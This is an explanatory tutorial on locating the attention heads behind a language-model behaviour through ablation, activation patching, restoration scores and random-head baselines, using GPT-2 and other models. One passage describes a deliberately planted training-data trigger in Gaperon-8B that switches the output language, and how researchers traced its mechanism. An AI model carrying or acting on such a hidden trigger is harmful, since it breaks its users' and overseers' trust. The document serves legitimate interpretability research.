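# Finding the Attention Heads Behind a Behaviour: Ablation, Activation Patching, Restoration Scores and Random-Head Floors

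## Attention heads, the residual stream and the question of localization

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such predictions by the calculations inside the network. One of its basic tasks is localization, which means finding the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or abandoning a correct answer under pressure. The usual candidates are attention heads, small units that copy information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 attention heads, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 1,200.

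Much of the interest in localization is practical. If a few heads were responsible for a model's tendency to flatter its users, one could monitor or alter those heads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that finding a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. They add that most current methods explain only how a model produces a single word, so nearly all the experiments below use questions with one-word answers.

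### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose structure suits this kind of search. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a simpler network that transforms the vector at each token position separately.

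A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives. It adds to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis of small transformers on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and they call the running total at each position the residual stream. Write $r_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ for the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ for the output of its MLP layer. Then

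$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, use the same formula and call each head and each MLP layer a component. If one applies the formula layer after layer, the final residual stream turns out to be the token's initial vector plus the output of every component in the model. For GPT-2 small, with twelve heads and one MLP layer in each of its twelve layers, that makes 156 terms besides the initial vector.

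This sum lets us speak of a single head's contribution, but its terms are not independent. Each component computes its output from the residual stream as it stands at that point, so a change in an early head changes the input of everything after it. Information that a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already there. The formula also leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector along the way. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, most of this operation amounts to multiplying by a single number, so the contributions are reweighted but still add up.

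An attention head's output depends on two separate calculations. The first assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and the head is said to "attend" to the positions with high weight. The second determines what information the head takes from those positions and in what form it adds that information to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP layer reads only the stream at its own position, so it can use information from other positions only after attention heads have moved it there.

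### Logits and the answer direction

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes such sentences and calls the task indirect object identification, after Mary's grammatical role. To choose the next token, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream at the last position with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. This score is the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

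Mary's logit alone reveals little, because many things can raise it that have nothing to do with telling Mary from John. The more useful quantity is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = r \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Here $r$ is the final residual stream at the last position, after the last rescaling, and $u$ is an unembedding vector. The vector in brackets is the answer direction. A component that pushes the residual stream along this direction raises Mary's logit relative to John's. A component that pushes at right angles to it, however strongly, does not change the logit difference, except through any effect on the rescaling.

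Raising $e$ to the logit difference gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It gave the right name an average probability of 49%, presumably because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an analysis of the model's mistakes on the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. The difference from 99.3% is probably due to scoring, since a model can rank Mary above John and still rank another word above both.

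### Why observation does not settle the question

The localization question is which terms in the sum the model needs in order to prefer Mary to John.

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not whether later components use what the head adds. A head that attends from the end of the sentence to "Mary" may therefore seem responsible for the answer when it isn't. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the long dispute over interpreting attention patterns and describes two findings from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns can yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that deleting heavily weighted tokens often changed little, while deleting lightly weighted ones sometimes ruined the answer.

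Another approach is to test what information the residual stream contains. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, to recover some fact, such as the right answer or the grammatical number of the subject. Probes often succeed, but they may be relying on information that the model never uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the chance rate.

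Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information a probe can decode from them, on a task where they knew what the model had to track. They trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. They then cut the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they cut a random link. The models put about 98% or more of their attention weight on the matching bracket, so the attention pattern would have identified the right link, but only the cut showed that the link mattered. These models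 had two layers with one head each, which makes the result clear but limits how far it generalizes.

Larger models show a similar gap between where a distinction is easiest to read and where the model depends on it most. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Google's Gemma-2 to agree with users out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Probes separated these styles perfectly from layer 14 onward. Removing the directions that distinguished the styles had little effect on the output at layer 18, where the styles were furthest apart. For two of the styles, removing these directions several layers later did about 80 times as much damage.

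Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the residual stream into thousands of directions, or features. Some features mattered both to the probe and, by a gradient estimate, to the model's answer. Removing these flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used to select the features, the rates were 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features, so the gap remained but was much narrower.

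### Editing the model instead

Observation alone doesn't settle the question, so researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on its answer. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by comparison with medicine. A doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence twice and change exactly one thing between runs.

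Vig and colleagues use the example prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of that change passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". For attention heads, they used sentences about two people and a pronoun, and replaced the head's attention weights with those from the altered sentence.

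Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. A large loss suggests that the model needs the component, but a small loss may only mean that another component can compensate. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two matched prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not, and copy a component's output from one run into the other. When they copy the clean output into the corrupted run, the component's restoration score is the amount of the behaviour that returns.

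Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures a component's direct contribution to the logit difference by taking the dot product of its output with the answer direction, without editing the model. It takes little compute, but it omits the component's effects through later layers. The random-head floor is the score that the same intervention gets on randomly chosen heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, compares zeroing its top-ranked heads with zeroing an equal number from outside the ranked sets. A selected set of heads has to beat that floor because a head ablation "is not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role" (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, 2026).

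### From pruning heads to tracing circuits

Researchers first intervened on attention heads to find out how many a model could do without. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, changed the translation score significantly when removed, and removing four of those improved it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model for a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, the standard translation score, and the specialized heads were the last to be removed. Vig and colleagues studied one behaviour, gender bias, instead of general performance, and found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening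 on all of them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions to study factual recall. They corrupted the subject of sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with random noise, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Later that year Wang and colleagues assembled 26 heads of GPT-2 small into a circuit, a connected set of components that together perform a task, and this circuit alone retained 87% of the logit difference between Mary and John. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence, other heads compensated and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Such compensation has been a difficulty for the method ever since.

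Later work has traced some behaviours mainly to attention heads and others mainly to MLP layers. Meng and colleagues found that, at the last token of the subject, restoring a middle MLP layer raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention there raised it by 1.6 at most. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found the reverse when they studied how misleading passages cause a model to abandon a correct answer. In Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, one or a few heads accounted for most of the effect and the MLP layers for much less. The strongest head in Llama-3 was head 24 of layer 17. A search that tested only heads would have missed the main site that Meng and colleagues found.

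## Choosing the prompt pair and the measure of behaviour

Before editing anything inside a model, researchers choose which two prompts to compare and how to score the answer. Both choices affect which heads appear to matter.

Activation patching finds the components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, so changing the corrupted prompt changes what the experiment tests. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

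### Noise against a matched swap

There are two common ways to corrupt a prompt. One, used by Meng and colleagues, is to add random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. This works on almost any prompt because it doesn't require a second one. The other way is to replace the key token with a related one. Changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" changes the right answer from Paris to Rome. In the name task, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

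Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and used each prompt in turn as the clean one. They restored the MLP layers at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with what Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak almost vanished with the swap. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under the swap.

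On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, however, the swap gave sharper peaks than noise, by up to a factor of four.

Their test on attention heads used 500 name prompts in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. When they scored the answer by logit difference, both methods detected the same five helpful heads, and noise also detected a sixth. When they scored it by the probability of the right name, noise missed two of the five. It also marked head 10 of layer 0 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling that a name has occurred before. On clean prompts the head attends from the second "John" to the first, but noise largely removed this pattern.

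The disagreement was larger on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Measured by logit difference, each method detected five helpful heads, but the methods had only three in common. Earlier studies had found four of the swap's five heads using more elaborate techniques.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, and the name task gives some evidence for this. Some heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". After the swap, they attend to "John" in the same way. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

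Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. Someone who used only noise might conclude that these heads account for half of the behaviour, when the noise had also disturbed the name movers that depend on them. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they recommend the swap wherever a matching token exists.

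A more recent test on a larger model partly supports them. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French. Adding noise to the trigger should have returned the model to English, but in 6 of 10 test cases it produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags.

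They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger tokens. At layer 3, restoring the residual stream at the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words, probably because noise had corrupted the other trigger positions and heads in the next few layers still had to gather information from them. At layers 7, 15 and 31 of this model, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, and the overall account of the mechanism stayed the same.

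### What the two prompts share

A matched swap is precise because it holds almost everything constant, and this is also its main weakness. When a researcher copies a head's clean output into the corrupted run, the residual stream changes by

$$a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $a$ is the head's output in each run. If the head adds the same vector in both runs, the difference is zero and so is the measured effect, even if the model cannot answer without that head. In the name task, for example, both sentences call for a person's name next. A head that detects this does the same work on both prompts, and no patch between them will reveal it.

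In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, which makes the circuits simple enough to read. In one task, the code creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows when the variable's name appears again. The model uses two attention heads. One copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type. The other uses the name to find that place and carries the type to the end of the prompt.

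The two prompts in a pair differ in the variable's type but share its name. Patching only exchanges outputs within a pair, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though names vary between pairs. Gao and colleagues add that in early experiments patching made good scores easier to reach but gave circuits they found unsatisfying. They instead replaced components with their average output over the training data, which removes both the name and the type.

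A researcher who stays with patching can compare several corrupted prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of corrupted prompt changes what the experiment tests. If the model has to complete "The Colosseum is in", a corrupted prompt about the Louvre tests where the model handles the landmark. The same sentence in Italian tests where it represents the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" tests where it selects which fact to recall.

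In the name task, either of the two prompt pairs Zhang and Nanda tried would have missed relevant heads if used alone. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers by logit difference. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones, they detected all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads.

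*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing an input can also produce substantially different circuits, because different templates activate different ones. The choice of corruption method mattered less in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences. Several methods led to the same core mechanism, and which one was used mainly affected how many components the circuit included.

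A badly chosen pair can also produce false positives. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models handle prompts whose worked examples conflict. If one patches in activations from a prompt without the conflict, the model no longer has a conflict to resolve, so its answer improves. The patched heads then appear to resolve the conflict, even though they only encoded it.

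The two runs can also use the same prompt on a model before and after fine-tuning, with activations exchanged between the two versions. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) did this with whole layers of Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. This comparison cannot detect the role of anything that fine-tuning left unchanged.

Finally, the model has to behave differently on the two prompts. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied why models fail to count the letters in a word. They kept only pairs in which the model preferred the right count on the clean prompt and the logit difference fell by more than 0.5 on the corrupted one. A restoration score divides by this gap, so a tiny gap would turn small fluctuations into large scores. Because of this filter, their patching results describe only the prompts on which the model favoured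 the right count, and most of the models scored close to chance on the task.

### Five measures of the same answer

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's top choice is right. It is often too coarse to rank heads.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and a single wrong answer the remaining 0.05. Removing one head changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, and the logit difference falls by 93%. Accuracy stays at 100% because the model still prefers the right answer, so by that measure the head looks irrelevant.

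Suppose the model already gets a question wrong, giving the right answer a probability of 0.04 and a wrong one 0.60. Removing a head cuts the right answer's probability to 0.01 and leaves the wrong answer's at 0.60. Accuracy stays at zero, although the right answer is now only a quarter as likely. The table gives the change in each measure, using natural logarithms.

| Measure | Right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55 | Right answer falls from 0.04 to 0.01 |
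|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no change (100%) | no change (0%) |
| Probability | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| Log-probability | −0.55 | −1.39 |
| Logit difference | −2.74 | −1.39 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The measures rank the two heads differently. The head in the first case is thirteen times as important as the head in the second by probability, but less important by log-probability. Both cases occur in practice. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0.0% on the arithmetic task, which is why the paper ranks heads by log-probability.

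Accuracy is also misleading when many heads each contribute a little, because only the head that happens to push the answer over the threshold gets credit. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy reasonable for checking a finished circuit, since the ultimate concern is whether the answer is right.

Probability is continuous, but the same change in logit difference affects it very differently depending on where the model starts. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1, and from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was 4. Datta and colleagues avoided probability in their restoration scores because it falls so quickly once a token drops out of the top predictions that the scores become noisy.

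Log-probability, the logarithm of the right answer's probability, registers changes when the right answer is unlikely but saturates when it is nearly certain. If the probability is already 0.95, the log-probability can rise by only 0.05, however much a head adds to the logit. Log-probability also cannot distinguish a head that raises Mary relative to John from one that raises every name.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's entire output with that of the clean run:

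$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and $P$ is the output of the run under test. This measure does not require choosing a wrong answer in advance. It counts any departure from the clean output, including those irrelevant to the task, such as a shift in probability between two wrong words.

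The logit difference avoids several of these problems. Apart from the effect of the final rescaling, a head's contribution changes it by the same amount whatever its starting value. A contribution that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out.

The main weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely. Suppose that in the corrupted run the model gives "John" a probability of 0.90 and "Mary" 0.05, and in the clean run the reverse. A patch that damages the model might leave both names at 0.02. The logit difference then moves from −2.89 to 0, halfway to its clean value of 2.89, and the patch gets a restoration score of 50%, even though "Mary" is less likely than in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the separate logits or log-probabilities as well. They suggest computing several measures, which takes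 little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree.

The choice of prompt pair and measure can change a published conclusion. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of patching MLP layers at that token and, separately, at the subject's middle tokens. With the matched swap, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total by probability but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total by logit difference.

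### Heads that work against the right answer

Some heads push the model away from the right answer, and a poor measure can hide them. In the name task, Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, and called them negative name movers. If a search misses these heads, a circuit with only some of the helpful heads may seem to reproduce the full behaviour, because the heads that oppose it are missing too.

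After swapping the second "John" for "Mary", Zhang and Nanda detected both harmful heads by logit difference but only the one in layer 10 by probability. The original answer had an average probability of just 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, and patching the head in layer 11 lowered the probability by only 0.022. When they corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, and they detected both heads by probability too.

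Replacing all the names with unrelated ones left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005 in the corrupted run. Probability then detected neither head, but the logit difference detected both. KL divergence was not a reliable substitute, because it worked when the second "John" was swapped but missed both heads when only the first two names were replaced.

Datta and colleagues, who scored their patches by logit difference, found a head of this kind in Qwen2.5-3B. Patching the clean output of head 4 in layer 32 into the corrupted run weakened the model's preference for the right letter count by about 10 to 15% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

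## Removing heads by ablation

Once the prompts and the measure are settled, a researcher can remove a head from the model and see how much of the behaviour is lost. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) did this in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, using a task in which every worked example is off by one: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7. Google's Gemma-2 9B did so on 86% of questions when the prompt contained sixteen examples. Ye and colleagues tested six heads that an earlier search had suggested were the source of the extra one.

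1. They ran the model on the off-by-one prompts and recorded its accuracy.
2. They ran it on matched prompts with ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=?) and cached, or saved, the outputs of the six heads.
3. They ran the off-by-one prompts again and overwrote the six heads' outputs with the cached ones. Every later layer then worked from the altered residual stream.
4. They measured accuracy again and compared it with the first run.

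Accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads in the same way changed very little.

To score heads individually, researchers repeat the procedure with one head at a time. If $m$ is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, the effect of ablating head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = m(\text{clean run}) - m(\text{clean run with } h \text{ replaced})$$

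averaged over the prompts. A positive value means that the model did worse without the head. GPT-2 small needs 144 such runs, one per head. The whole GPT-2 analysis in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, which includes these runs, took about 200 seconds without a graphics processor.

### What goes in the head's place

Ye and colleagues took their replacement values from a matched prompt, which makes their ablation a form of activation patching. There are several alternatives. To see how they differ, it helps to split the head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, does:

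$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is whatever is particular to this prompt.

| Ablation | What replaces $a(x)$ | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | What does the model lose without $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ together? |
| Mean | $\mu$ | What does it lose without $\delta(x)$ alone? |
| Resample | the head's output on a random other prompt | What happens when the head's output belongs to a different prompt? |
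| Counterfactual | the head's output on the matched corrupted prompt | What depends on the difference between the two prompts? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do with any fixed value in the head's place? |

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use because it needs no reference prompts, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model". If a head adds roughly the same vector $\mu$ on every prompt, the later layers were trained with that vector present. Removing it can put the residual stream into a state that never occurred in training, and some of the resulting drop in performance may come from this disturbance rather than the lost information.

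Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how far from neutral a zero can be. They studied single neurons in models that judge statements true or false, and gave every true statement a false partner with the same wording except for one detail. For a replacement value $v$, they define the dose as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is now the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1.

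Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5 removes the difference between the two. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5, which is five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value, in the same direction. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but not for every pair. When the two values are close together, even a small departure from their midpoint is a large dose.

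How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most relevant to each of a set of grammatical rules, first with zeros and then with means. The two sets of accuracy drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were almost exactly zero in the other models but often far from zero in GPT-2, so zeroing a GPT-2 unit changes much more than replacing it with its mean. These were individual units, not heads, but the result is a reason for caution about the many zero-ablation studies of GPT-2.

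*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small comparison of zero and mean ablation. Zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on grade-school maths problems by 40.6%, and replacing the same heads' outputs with their means lowered it by 36.3%. The difference is within the variation between samples.

Mean ablation leaves $\mu$ in place, so, like patching between matched prompts, it misses a head that does the same thing on every prompt. The mean may also be a vector that the head never produces. In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation instead. Resampling always inserts a real output, but the result depends on which prompt that output came from, so researchers have to average over many draws.

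### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), proposed separating the damage done by ablation into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of the information the head's output carried about this prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement output itself, either because it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or because it conflicts with what the other components have computed.

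Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete everything the head's output carried about the particular prompt. If one of them does more damage than another, Li and Janson argue, the excess must be spoofing. They therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives $a^*$, so the mean serves as a starting value, which gradient descent then improves.

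On the name task in GPT-2 small, they measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP layer. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. They argue that about nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. They also ranked the components by each method. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

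The method requires a separate optimization for each component, and the constant is only optimal for the prompts used to find it. The constant can also include whatever those prompts have in common, so the method, like mean ablation, misses contributions that don't vary across those prompts.

### How the method changes the score

Researchers also test whole circuits by ablating everything outside them and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in a test of this kind to get the 87% they reported for their 26-head circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes in procedure. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating the connections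 between components gave higher scores than ablating their whole outputs. Some combinations scored above 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others scored below 0%, which means it preferred the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the intact model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

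Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task, and they do not conclude that one method is right. Their example is a tiny transformer whose true mechanism was known because a program had set its weights directly. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the position information intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, against a list of connections that are necessary under zero ablation, and none recovered the full list. All three recovered the list perfectly when Miller and colleagues replaced it with the list of connections necessary under resampling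 and tested connections throughout.

For the name task, they advise zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the question is only how the model chooses between the names.

Later researchers have not settled on one replacement method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localization methods, includes fixed counterfactual prompts so that different groups can make the same replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows that practice and ablates everything outside a circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros and repeats its main experiments with means. Testing two replacements is a sensible minimum, because if a head matters under only one, its score may be due to the replacement.

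### A hook in the wrong place

The code may also fail to ablate the head at all. Researchers usually edit a model's activations with a hook, a function that intercepts the numbers passing into or out of part of the network. The ablation fails when they attach the hook on the wrong side of a matrix multiplication.

In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads in a layer produces 64 numbers per token. The attention block places them side by side in one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection $W_O$. The result is what enters the residual stream. As *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to a sum with one term per head:

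$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_h W_O^{(h)}$$

Here $O_h$ is the head's own 64 numbers and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of the matrix that multiplies them. Setting $O_h$ to zero removes that head's term and leaves the other terms unchanged.

The vector has 768 numbers both before and after the multiplication. The first 64 belong to the first head before the multiplication, but afterwards each of the first 64 can contain contributions from all twelve heads. Code that zeroes the first 64 numbers of the block's output therefore runs without an error, but it removes a small part of every head's contribution without fully removing any head.

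*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports this mistake in existing code and measures its effect on the results. GPT-2 small had to complete a repeated list of four words, so that after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" the right answer is the fourth word. The study zeroed each of the 144 heads with both the mistaken and the correct method, and recorded the fall in the right answer's log-probability over 100 examples. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads had none in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top heads again did not overlap. The heads chosen by the correct method beat matched random heads on held-out examples.

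The hook should go on the input to the output projection. In PyTorch, the library most of this research uses, that means a forward pre-hook on the projection (named `c_proj` in the common GPT-2 code), not a forward hook on the attention block. The same location works for other replacements. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) inserted each head's mean activation immediately before the projection.

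The width of the slice also needs checking. In some models, the heads' combined width differs from the residual stream's, so dividing the stream's width by the number of heads gives the wrong slice. The code for *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids this by reading the width from the projection itself. The paper also notes that all rankings must give the same score once every head is removed, which is a useful check. However, this check would not catch the misplaced hook, because zeroing every slice of the output also removes the whole output. The GPT-2 study includes a better test, which confirms that the hook changes only the requested slice of the projection's input.

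### Self-repair

Even a correct ablation can understate a head's contribution because other heads can compensate for its absence, as Wang and colleagues found when they removed the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight backup heads, which do little name moving on a normal run, made up for most of the loss. When the name movers and the backups were removed together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

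Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit, the part DLA captures.

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later changes offset 60% of the loss.

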